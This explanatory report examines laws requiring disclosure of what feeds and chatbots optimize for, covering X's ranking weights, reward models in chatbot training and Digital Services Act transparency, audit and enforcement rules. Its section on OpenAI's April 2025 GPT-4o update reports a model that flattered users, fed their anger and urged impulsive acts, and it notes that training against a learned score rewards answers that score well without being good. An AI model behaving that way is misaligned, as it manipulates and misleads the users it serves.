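# Legal mandates for disclosing what recommender systems and AI models are optimized for

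## What feeds and chatbots are optimized for, and what a law can make a company disclose

Recommender systems select or order the items a user sees, such as posts in a social feed, the next video, or products on a shopping page. Chatbots use a language model to answer users in conversation. Companies build or train both to increase some measure, called the optimization objective. This may be predicted clicks and replies for a feed, and is a score that answers receive during training for a chatbot.

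A system can do well on the measure it is optimized for and still serve people badly. Cooper and Arnao (2025) point out in *Fixing the Feeds* that users may comment on or share a post out of anger or impulse, and may regret it later. Chatbot users may give high ratings to answers that flatter them.

Legislators have begun to require companies to disclose some information about these measures. The European Union does so in the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and the AI Act, which covers AI models. California has a law on training data, and Minnesota has one on feed ranking. Several US states regulate companion chatbots, which they define in varying words as chatbots that have a human-like, continuing relationship with the user. Much of the legislative effort has gone to feeds. Cooper and Arnao count more than 75 bills on the design and operation of algorithms that US state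 and federal lawmakers introduced between 2023 and March 2025, more than a dozen of which had become law. Feeds and chatbots get their objectives in quite different ways, and whether a duty written for feeds also covers chatbot training depends on those differences.

### How a feed ranks posts

Ranking starts from a pool of candidate posts. For each one, the software estimates how likely this particular user is to like it, reply to it, share it and so on. Such countable actions go by the collective name of engagement. The software then multiplies each probability by a weight, the number that sets how much that action counts toward the post's score, and adds up the products:

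score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

The posts with the highest totals go to the top. Machine-learned models estimate the probabilities from records of what users have done. People at the company choose the weights.

In the spring of 2023, Twitter, now X, published its recommendation code and the weights in its engagement formula. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that this was the first time a major platform had published its engagement formula. He also noticed that the formula was missing from the code itself, because Twitter adjusted the weights so often that it stored them elsewhere and had to publish them separately.

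Twitter's file gave a like a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1.0 and a reply 13.5, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. Social Media Today lists further weights from the company's documentation: 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with, and 10 for opening the conversation and staying at least two minutes. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, relays one early reading that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, rather than 13.5. Twitter had already updated the file once by the time Narayanan wrote, which probably explains the difference.

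Suppose the top post in a user's feed will be either a friend's holiday photograph or a stranger's complaint about a new parking charge. The weights below are Twitter's, for three of the actions in its formula, and the probabilities are invented.

| Action | Weight | Photograph: probability | Photograph: points | Complaint: probability | Complaint: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.06 | 0.030 |
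| Retweet | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.01 | 0.135 | 0.03 | 0.405 |
| **Score** | | | **0.305** | | **0.445** |

The complaint ranks higher, although the user is five times as likely to like the photograph. Nine tenths of the complaint's score comes from a 3% chance of a reply. If the reply weight drops from 13.5 to 5 while the user, the posts and the predictions stay the same, the photograph scores 0.15 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.22 and the complaint scores 0.03 + 0.01 + 0.15 = 0.19, so the photograph ranks higher. The two posts tie at a weight of 6.5.

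The code that X published in August 2026 gives replies a base weight of 5, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of that code. The August release was much larger than the one in 2023. It included the parameters that weight the different signals, according to a TechCrunch article excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Pensler writes in *Auf GitHub*, a German news report on the release, that outsiders can run the scoring and ranking parts on their own machines.

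Published weights are easy to misread. The August code gave a predicted report of a post a weight of −234 and a predicted like a weight of 0.5, which led some people to claim that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that this is wrong, because each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will act, and the formula doesn't count what other people have done. If the model puts the chance of a report at one in ten thousand, the post loses 0.0234 points, about what a 5% chance of a like would add. Rare actions need large weights to make a difference, so a table of weights is not a ranking of what the company values. To know how much replies drive a feed, a reader also needs the typical probabilities.

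The numbers also go out of date. Mick, an X user who follows each release of the code, records in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on a predicted "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December 2026, in four steps. Over the same months, the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty shrank from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times. Only the proportions between weights affect the order of posts, so a company that disclosed the "not interested" weight alone would have left readers believing that the penalty had become harsher when it had become milder relative to a like.

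The sum does not determine the final order either. X cuts the score of a post from an account the user does not follow to 75%, and the score of an author's second post in the same feed to 62.5%. Mick found that one switch in the ranking was missing from the public code, so outsiders could not confirm whether a new rule was live. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* similarly notes that the published code does not make clear what part X's Grok AI model plays in ordering the feed.

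The objective has also changed over time. In 2023 the algorithm apparently did not predict how long a user would pause over a post, which Narayanan welcomed because rewarding involuntary attention favours material that people cannot help staring at. The August 2026 code gives a small weight to each predicted second of viewing. In October Elon Musk said that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether users finish reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

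Despite these complications, a company can write down a feed's objective as a list of named actions with a number beside each.

### How a chatbot gets its objective

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Post-training then shapes how it answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. The company trains the model on examples of ideal answers, written by people or by existing models. Then it has the model answer prompts, rates the answers, and uses the ratings, called the reward signal, to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

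Human beings cannot grade every answer in a process that runs through enormous numbers of them, so developers commonly train a second model to do the grading. They show raters two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The collected choices are preference data. From them a reward model learns to give any answer a number, r, such that the gap between two numbers predicts the raters' choice. In the usual form,

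probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, raters are equally likely to choose either. If A scores 1 point higher, raters would choose it about 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88%. AI judges can replace the human raters.

Developers usually combine a reward model with other signals. Automatic checks can test whether a program runs or a calculation is correct, and an AI judge can grade answers against written rules. OpenAI wants its signals to capture whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its Model Spec (its published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. Developers often subtract a penalty when the model drifts far from its starting point, because a model trained against a learned score for long enough tends to find answers that score high without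 being good.

Chatbots also have weights, and OpenAI writes that the "relative weighting" of the signals shapes the resulting behaviour. But a reader would learn much less from a list of those weights than from Twitter's list. Each weight in a feed belongs to a plainly named action, such as a reply, while a weight in a chatbot may belong to a reward model, which is itself trained. If the reward model's raters tended to prefer confident or flattering answers, it will score such answers highly, but that preference is spread across its parameters and not listed as a separate weight. To find it, an outsider would need the preference data, the instructions to the raters, or the chance to run the reward model on test answers.

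Feeds and chatbots also differ in when their objectives take effect. X can change a weight in its ranking formula and alter the next feed that a user loads. A chatbot's reward signal changes the model's parameters during training, and the trained model ordinarily answers users without a reward model running beside it. An inspector who examined only the live chatbot would find nothing that corresponds to the ranking formula. To undo the effect of a bad signal, a company has to retrain the model or restore an older one. Legislators who want a useful record of the objective therefore need one that dates from the time of training.

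The finished model's behavior may not exactly match what the reward favors. A feed's software computes the score and sorts by it every time, whereas training only makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that scored well on the training prompts. How it will respond to prompts unlike those is an open question, and training may have produced behavior that nobody intended. So even with a perfect description of the reward, a reader would still need evidence of how the model behaves.

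### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

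OpenAI published two explanations within days. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it ordinarily uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users to teach its models, and that in this update it "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the longer, more specific account of 2 May, it said that the update had added a reward signal based on those ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

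OpenAI gave no numbers, but a hypothetical example shows why the weights matter. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model could give a candid answer or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the candid answer 0.7 and the flattering one 0.4, while the signal from user ratings scores them 0.3 and 0.8. If user ratings make up a fifth of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 0.62 to 0.48. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.60 to 0.50. The two answers tie when user ratings make up 37.5%. Someone who knew only that user ratings were part of the reward could not tell which answer the training favored.

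In OpenAI's usual tests before the launch, the evaluations run without users looked good on the whole, but none that the company used in launch decisions measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares them with the rest, people seemed to like the update. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about the change in its tone and style. OpenAI launched the update despite these doubts because the test results were favourable, and later called that "the wrong call".

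The favourable A/B result is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had just been added to the reward. A model trained toward answers that earn a thumbs-up will tend to score well on a test that counts them, even if it has become worse in other ways.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and hedged the causes: user ratings "likely" amplified the shift, and the memory feature made matters worse in some cases. What matters for disclosure law is more limited than the full causal story. Three facts about the episode would have let an outsider see the problem coming, or at least ask the right question:

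- user ratings entered GPT-4o's reward in April 2025;
- those ratings counted for a certain amount against the other signals;
- the experiments on users gave certain results.

One useful test of any disclosure law is whether it would have revealed these three facts about GPT-4o, and to whom. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the change to the reward a week after the rollout, once the update had failed in public. Neither of its accounts gives the weight of the ratings. For the experiments, they report only the direction of the result, without figures, the number of participants or the length of the trial. They are vague even about the nature of the primary signal. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary on a DeepLearning.AI site, refers to other "reward models" that lost influence, where OpenAI had mentioned only a signal.

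### What a law can require, and who can receive it

After the Twitter release, Narayanan advised caring less about code. He thought the essential information was how a company configures its system, meaning the signals it takes in and the way it defines engagement. He doubted that companies could release the learned models, because of users' privacy, and thought that understanding the feedback between users and the system would take research and experiments. Cooper and Arnao, who take a similar view, call on companies to publish every source of input data with its weight, the way they measure long-term value to users, the metrics by which they assess product teams, and the results of long experiments. Their essay presents the Better Feeds guidelines, after which a model bill is named. All of this concerns feeds, but each item has a counterpart in chatbots.

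| A law can require | For a feed | For a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Data behind the predictions, such as past clicks and follows | Preference data, user ratings and other material for post-training |
| Weights | The number beside each predicted action | The relative weight of each reward signal |
| Training objective | What the prediction models learn to predict | What the reward signals favour, including the instructions to raters |
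| Team metrics | Figures that decide whether a product team has succeeded, such as time spent | The same, such as ratings or return visits |
| Experiment results | Effects of a design change on users | Results of user tests before and after an update |

How much each disclosure item reveals depends on how it is drafted, as the item on inputs shows. OpenAI's first account describes user ratings as a regular part of its method, so a general statement that the company "uses feedback to improve its models" could have been true both before and after the April update, and would have revealed nothing. Only a duty to report each new reward signal when it was added would have caught the change. The faulty version was gone within a week, so an annual report would have come too late to warn anyone.

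The metrics a company uses to judge its teams can influence a recommender system's weights. If a company judges a team by time spent, the team has reason to adjust the weights until time spent goes up, and a published list of weights will show the adjustments but not the reason for them. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Fixing the Feeds* (2025), a longer version of Cooper and Arnao's essay, none of the disclosures that platforms make under Article 27 of the Digital Services Act describes how the company evaluates a recommender system's success.

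For experiments, Cooper and Arnao favour holdout groups, in which the company keeps some users on the old version for twelve months or more and compares them with everyone else. This method suits harm that builds too slowly for a brief A/B test to detect. OpenAI concluded that it had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time, which a holdout measures. But a holdout could not have stopped the April update. When a change causes harm within days, the useful disclosure is the result of the short test, the measures it used and any doubts the testers recorded.

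A legislature must also choose who receives the information. Publishing it lets anyone compare companies and helps users and journalists notice changes. But it also helps people game rankings, and it gives companies their best argument for vagueness, which is that competitors can read public documents too. Narayanan did not think the risk of gaming justified secrecy, because platforms can detect gaming and make their systems more resistant to it.

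A regulator can receive trade secrets in confidence and punish false answers, but it needs staff who know what to ask for. An auditor can check whether a disclosure matches the running system, which readers of a public file cannot do. For example, an auditor with access could look up the switch missing from X's code. Researchers can connect an objective with its effects on people if they get data on what users saw and did as well as a description of the system. A business customer, such as a firm that builds a tutoring service on another company's model, inherits whatever behavior that model's post-training rewarded, and may want to know when the rewards change. But what the customer learns under a contract may never reach the people who use the service.

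In *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms*, a paper for the R Street Institute, a US think tank, Withrow and Weissmann (2025) sort American proposals for regulating platform algorithms into design rules, liability for what they recommend, and transparency mandates. They argue that most of the mandates under consideration would do more harm than good and that many raise serious problems under the First Amendment, the US constitution's guarantee of free speech. Their argument covers only the algorithms that platforms use to deliver and moderate content, and they say the systems behind large language models would need a separate examination.

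## What the Digital Services Act makes platforms tell users about recommendations

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, sets out what online platforms must tell users about recommendations. Article 38 adds a duty for very large online platforms and search engines, which are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated for the Act's strictest rules.

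### What the two articles require

Article 3(s) defines a recommender system as a "fully or partially automated system used by an online platform" to suggest specific information to users in its interface, or to prioritize that information. The definition covers search results and systems "otherwise determining the relative order or prominence of information displayed", which is broad enough to include the order of comments under a post or a list of accounts to follow. It does not mention the measure that a company wants the system to increase.

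Under Article 27(1), reproduced in Prighter's *Recommender system transparency*, a platform must describe the "main parameters" of its recommender systems in its terms and conditions, "in plain and intelligible language". It must also describe "any" options users have to modify or influence those parameters, so a platform that offers no options has none to describe. In the doctoral thesis *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act*, Fabbri (2026) points out that smaller platforms arguably have no interest in creating such options.

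Article 27(2) requires the main parameters to "explain why certain information is suggested to the recipient of the service" (the Act's term for a user). They must include at least the criteria "most significant in determining the information suggested" and "the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters". In *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, the law firm Freshfields interprets this to mean that platforms do not have to give information on every parameter. It also interprets the terms-and-conditions duty as not applying to search engines, which affects whether Article 27 could apply to ChatGPT.

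Under Article 27(3), a platform that offers several options affecting the order of items must let users select one and change it at any time. The control must be "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the interface where the platform ranks the items.

Under Article 38, very large services must offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. On Instagram, this option shows posts in reverse chronological order. Users can therefore leave the personalized ranking without knowing what it maximizes. The alternative can still use engagement, since a feed that ranked posts by overall popularity, identically for everyone, would not involve profiling.

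### Whether "main parameters" include the objective

Suppose a video service ranks clips by predicted watch time, and its terms accurately list the data it uses as your past likes, the accounts you follow and the clips you have watched. A second service could publish the same list but use the data to rank clips by how likely you are to say in a survey that they were worth your time. If a prank video has a predicted watch time of 50 seconds and a 30% chance of a good survey answer, and a science clip has 20 seconds and 70%, the first service ranks the prank higher and the second ranks the science clip higher. A user who read both lists could not tell which service ranks by watch time and which by predicted survey answers.

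Whether the first service has complied depends on what "main parameters" means. On a wide reading, it has not, because a list of inputs shows only what information the software used, while Article 27(2) requires an explanation of why it suggested one thing over another. The duty to give reasons for the parameters' relative importance also supports the wide reading. Past viewing may count for more than hashtags because it better predicts how long the user will watch, and the service can hardly give that reason without mentioning that the software predicts watch time.

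The European Commission's *Guidelines on ranking transparency pursuant to Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2020) give this reading some support. They interpret nearly the same phrase in an older law, the Platform-to-Business Regulation, which requires marketplaces and search engines to explain their rankings to the businesses that depend on them. A bare list of parameters is not enough under the guidelines. Providers could identify the main parameters by considering "what drove the design of the algorithm in the first place", and should name whatever matters most to the ranking, whether or not anyone can influence it.

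In its more recent guidelines on protecting minors, the Commission asks platforms to explain each recommendation, including "the parameters used and the user signals collected" (quoted in Fabbri). This wording also suggests that parameters are not simply the signals, since the Commission would otherwise have had no need to mention both.

On the narrow reading, the first service has done enough. Article 27 does not mention objectives, metrics or optimization, and a ranking's parameters are ordinarily understood as the factors that go into it. Freshfields gives watch history, time spent, location and user ratings as examples. The European Commission's 2020 guidelines also support this reading, since they say that explaining relative importance does not require a provider to disclose "the exact weighting of the main parameters" or its algorithms. The Commission mentioned what drove the design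 as advice on how to identify the main parameters, with examples such as a wish to show consumers local or cheap goods, and did not tell providers to publish it. Fabbri infers that, if the guidelines are the right point of reference for Article 27, the Commission may not expect platforms to publish their metrics and weights.

The guidelines may not be the right point of reference, because they are not binding and concern an older regulation. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, notes that the older regulation protects only business users, while Article 27 mainly protects consumers. The older regulation also expressly exempts providers from disclosing algorithms, or information that would let people manipulate search results, while the text of Article 27 contains no such exception. The Commission has since proposed to repeal the older regulation.

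The wide reading seems better, at least for a general statement of the objective. A platform can state its objective without disclosing its weights, and the passage about exact weighting protects only the weights. For example, a company could write "we rank videos by how long we expect you to watch them" without revealing any numbers. But even if the wide reading prevailed, users might not learn much. A platform could write that it recommends videos it thinks you will enjoy, which also sounds like an objective but is compatible with nearly any formula.

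Instagram's audit report shows that a more useful definition of "main parameters" is workable. In the passage Fabbri quotes, the main parameters are the top "Predictive Events" and the signals behind them. A predictive event is a model's estimate of the "probability that some event or action will occur". Under this definition, the disclosure should include the predicted actions, which are an essential part of a feed's objective. It still omits the weights, which decided the order of the two posts in the Twitter example.

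Under either reading, Article 27 would have revealed little about the GPT-4o update of April 2025, even if it had covered ChatGPT. If OpenAI had listed user ratings among its main parameters, the entry could have been the same before and after the update. OpenAI would have had to make at most a general remark about the ratings' relative importance, and Article 27 does not require platforms to publish the results of experiments on users.

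### What platforms have published

Fabbri found no Commission guidance on how to apply Article 27, and platforms have decided for themselves. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) compared the definitions of "main parameters" in the first round of audits under the Act. TikTok defined them as "broad categories of signals" and Snap as the "primary factors determining output". Pinterest stayed close to the Act's wording. Google (for YouTube) and X did not define the term.

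The most detailed comparison of the results is *Auditing Recommender Systems for User Empowerment*, which Fabbri wrote with Ludovico Boratto for the 2025 RecSys conference and later made a chapter of the thesis. It covers Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. For each platform, Fabbri and Boratto read the independent audit report, the company's response to the audit, its systemic risk assessment and its transparency centre pages. They then checked whether the options described in these documents existed in the mobile app.

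They counted 442 signals and 55 control options across ten recommender systems for Instagram, and 170 signals and 22 options for TikTok, or about eight signals per control on each platform. YouTube did not break its disclosure down by recommender system. Google and TikTok evidently count different things as parameters. Google has put YouTube's total at more than 80 billion, which it sorts into 12 groups, while TikTok reports three main parameters: user interactions, content information and user information.

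A platform that lists more signals does not necessarily tell users more. Most of Instagram's signals are implicit, such as watch time, and its documents do not explain how much each one counts or why. Fabbri and Boratto conclude that if "relative importance" means relative weight, Instagram does not comply with Article 27(2), although its auditor decided otherwise. They make the same point about TikTok. Some disclosures also did not match the product. The relevant page did not mention Instagram's setting for the amount of political content in recommendations, and Meta claimed to offer a control over "low quality" content that Fabbri and Boratto could not find. Facebook's page on notifications left the main parameters blank until an update in March 2025.

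TikTok's Help Center gives a reasonably clear disclosure. Among the user interactions that influence the For You feed, it lists "content you like, share, comment on, and watch in full or skip". This may be useful, since some users will not have realized that skipping a video counts. But the list describes only the past behaviour that goes into the system, not what TikTok predicts from it, for example whether it predicts the next like, the seconds of viewing or a return to the app tomorrow. Readers also cannot tell whether finishing one video counts for more than liking ten.

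YouTube's list includes "watch time" without making clear whether this is an input (a record of what the user has watched) or an objective (a quantity the ranking is designed to increase). These examples fit the Knight-Georgetown Institute's finding that no Article 27 disclosure describes how a platform judges its recommender system's success.

The control options have the same limits, and none of those in the study lets a user choose what the system maximizes. Most of Instagram's are familiar features such as saving, muting, unfollowing, hiding and reporting. A few options go further. Instagram users can ask for more or less political or sensitive content, TikTok users can reset their feed, and YouTube users can choose topics from a list that YouTube generates for them. These all change the material the system works with.

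Three platforms are a small sample, and their documents come from the first round of reporting, so the counts may have changed since. Fabbri and Boratto could only compare what the companies wrote with what a user sees, so they could not check whether the disclosed signals were the most important ones.

### What the auditors accepted

The Act requires very large services to undergo an independent audit every year, and auditors could have settled some of these questions. The first audits of the three platforms covered August 2023 to June 2024 and reached very different conclusions.

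| Platform | Auditor | Art. 27(1): description and options | Art. 27(2): criteria and reasons | Art. 27(3): choice in the interface | Art. 38: option without profiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | EY | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| YouTube | EY | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| TikTok | KPMG | Negative | Positive | Negative | Negative |

Fabbri and Boratto found that the options on TikTok and the other two platforms differed only marginally, and attributed the auditors' different conclusions to how they read the law. KPMG held that an option under Article 27 must let users influence the main parameters, as TikTok had defined them, by some means beyond ordinary use of the app. It therefore did not count filters that only remove content, general settings such as language, or the non-personalized feed. EY accepted similar controls. KPMG also had a minor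 objection under Article 38, because the Stories feature had lacked a non-personalized option for part of the audit period.

The auditors also differed in how they tested the recommendation options. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 180 pages of public audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. For YouTube, EY inspected recommendations before and after the options were changed and determined that the options influenced the main parameters. For Facebook and Instagram, EY issued two nearly identical reports confirming that users could find and change the options. KPMG wrote that it could not obtain enough evidence to determine whether TikTok's options had worked properly throughout the period.

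Chapman considers the YouTube test the most robust of those in the first round. It is still rather weak evidence because EY did not report how large the influence was, as Solarova and colleagues point out. A control that changed one recommendation in a thousand might have passed. They object similarly that, under Article 38, an auditor can verify that an alternative feed exists without knowing whether it has eliminated profiling or only reduced some of the data that goes into it. They also noticed that the auditor that admitted the limits of its evidence gave negative conclusions, while positive conclusions came with unsupported claims of validation. The sample included only two audit firms, so this may reflect the firms' habits more than any general rule. The researchers also had no access to the confidential annexes, which may contain better tests.

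None of this testing covered what the recommender systems are optimized for. Chapman could not tell from the audits whether auditors had considered input data, predictions, scores or weights when they judged which criteria were most significant. In the Facebook audit, EY acknowledged that it had to interpret many of the Act's ambiguous terms using the company's "own legal determination, benchmark and/or definition". A company that defines its main parameters as categories of signals can thus pass an audit of Article 27(2) by listing those categories. Chapman wants a common definition that specifies what platforms must disclose about input data, values and weights.

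### Whether the notices are of any use

Verfassungsblog (2023) called the Article 27 duty "some progress" at a time when details of how platforms' recommendations worked were still scarce. Fabbri objects that hardly anybody reads terms and conditions, and argues that platforms should put explanations in the interface, next to the recommendations. But explanations shown there can still be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite earlier research on the reasons TikTok displays for individual videos, which found that TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to test accounts that had never commented on anything.

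Defenders of the duty can reply that its audience includes more than ordinary users. *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) argues that the effect of the Act's transparency rules depends critically on the oversight bodies that implement and apply them. On this view, even if users ignore a notice, it commits the company to a statement that an auditor, regulator or court can hold it to.

KPMG audited TikTok against the company's own definition of its main parameters and found that the company's controls did not influence those parameters. YouTube, which had defined less, passed. Under this approach, the company with the most definite statement runs the greatest risk of failing, and a company that has never stated its objective cannot be found to have misstated it. Enforcement can make notices more accurate, but it may also make them vaguer unless someone other than the platform sets the minimum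 content.

The first court ruling on these articles came in a case brought by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom rather than by the Commission. The group sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to the feed based on profiling after they had chosen the chronological one. In October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam found that Meta had breached Articles 27(3) and 38 and ordered it to preserve users' choice, although Article 27(3) does not expressly require this. According to Fabbri, Meta made the changes in January 2026 for all but about 4% of its Dutch users. An appeal court largely upheld the order in March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million.

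The ruling applies only in the Netherlands, but it shows that the duty to provide a choice can be enforced. It gives less reason to expect that the duty to describe the ranking will be enforceable. Anyone can check whether a feed switches back by closing and reopening the app, but checking a statement about what the feed maximizes would require access to the system, which the Act gives to regulators and, in part, to researchers.

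The Commission has so far relied on other parts of the Act in its case over TikTok's feed. In November 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to properly assess and reduce the risk that its For You feed draws users into "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos on subjects such as sadness or body image. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the findings rest on Articles 34 and 35, which require very large services to assess and mitigate the risks of their design. The Commission does not have to show under these articles that TikTok misdescribed its feed.

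## What regulators, auditors and researchers can obtain under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act allows regulators to demand internal data and explanations from very large platforms and search engines, so the Commission did not have to rely on TikTok's notices to users when it investigated the For You feed. The Act also makes these services pay for an outside audit every year and gives approved academics a way to obtain internal data for research, though most of this material never reaches the public.

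### What regulators and auditors can demand

Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that applies the Act. The most important one for a company is the coordinator of establishment, in the country where the company has its EU base. This is usually Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in autumn 2025, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What's Next*.

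Article 40(1) lets the coordinator of establishment or the Commission require data needed to check a service's compliance with the Act. Article 40(3) (reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*) also lets them require the company to explain "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of its algorithmic systems, expressly including recommender systems.

This wording is much better than the "main parameters" of Article 27 for finding out what a system is optimized for. A company could hardly explain the logic of its feed without saying which actions the software predicts and how much each one counts, and "testing" ought to cover A/B tests and holdout groups. If the Commission had designated ChatGPT by April 2025, a regulator could in principle have used Article 40(3) to ask for all three GPT-4o facts. But a company only has to answer the questions it gets, and an official who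 had not heard about the new reward signal would have had no reason to ask about it.

For very large services, the Commission can also request information, interview people, inspect premises, and order companies to preserve documents or provide access to databases and algorithms. It can fine a company up to 1% of its annual turnover for giving an incorrect or misleading answer to a request, and up to 6% for breaching the Act's main duties.

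Article 37 requires an annual audit, for which the company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and to its premises. The auditor judges whether the company has met its duties under the Act. No duty clearly requires a platform to state what its ranking formula maximizes, so an auditor can examine the formula without having to report this. The company may also remove confidential information from the published report, but the Commission and the coordinator receive the full text.

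### What the Commission has asked for and found

In July 2024 the Commission asked Amazon about the signals and other inputs in its recommender systems. On 2 October 2024 it asked YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok how their recommender systems were designed and how they worked, including the parameters their algorithms used, and gave them until 15 November to reply. The companies' answers remain confidential.

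The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023. On 17 January 2025 it asked X for internal documents about its recommender system and any recent changes to it, and ordered the company to preserve documents about changes it made during the rest of that year. Such an order is useful because ranking weights change often, and an inspector who looks at a live feed in December cannot tell what the formula was in March. In January 2026 the Commission extended the investigation to X's switch to a recommender system based on its Grok AI model.

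None of this has yet led to a penalty over ranking. On 5 December 2025, the Commission issued the first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, for breaches concerning the blue checkmarks X sold to users, its archive of advertisements, and its failure to give researchers access to public data.

The case against TikTok has gone furthest. The Commission opened it on 19 February 2024, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding*. A separate proceeding over TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching and liking videos, ended in August 2024 when TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards from the EU. In February 2026, two years after opening the main case, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed the harm from its app's addictive features. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's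 addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the "highly personalised recommender system" among these features. TikTok called the finding a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform, according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). Findings on the protection of minors followed in July, and findings on rabbit holes on 6 November.

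The November findings come closest to addressing what a feed is optimized for. The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences and stop relying on viewing time as a metric for recommendations, according to Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reported that officials described these demands as the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major social media platform's engagement-based recommendations. TikTok rejects the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" and can contest them before the Commission makes a final decision.

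Martin also reports that the investigators obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. They concluded that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly. One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". If so, a regulator can show that a feed harms people without learning its formula, and the power in Article 40(3) may matter less for proving harm than its wording suggests.

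TikTok's published risk assessment, which the Act also requires, leaves out details needed to judge its safeguards. The company uses what it calls dispersion models to avoid showing a series of similar videos on themes that could become a problem when watched repeatedly. Isola found that the report does not specify how much repetition these models allow. TikTok rates the remaining risk as medium, based partly on the number of videos it has removed for breaking its rules. Isola objects that dispersion applies to videos that do not break the rules, so the number of removals cannot show whether users still get repeated videos on the same theme.

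### A researcher's request from application to data

Researchers can also request internal data under Article 40(4), but the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* limits access to the "sole purpose" of studying systemic risks in the EU or the measures companies take against them. These risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health or minors. A researcher who wanted to know what TikTok's feed maximizes would therefore have to explain how the answer relates to one of these risks, such as harm to teenagers' mental health.

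The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), a supplementary law that took effect on 29 October 2025, sets out the procedure. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's request, one of the first made under it. The team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid political content spread on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that were hard to collect, and for internal material such as reports of content and guidelines for enforcing TikTok's rules.

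The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. Researchers can apply either to the coordinator of establishment or to the coordinator in their institution's country, and the team chose the Dutch authority. But only the coordinator of establishment, which for TikTok is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, can decide on an application, so the Dutch assessment was a non-binding opinion. Coimisiún na Meán rejected the application on 19 February 2026, around the 80-working-day limit.

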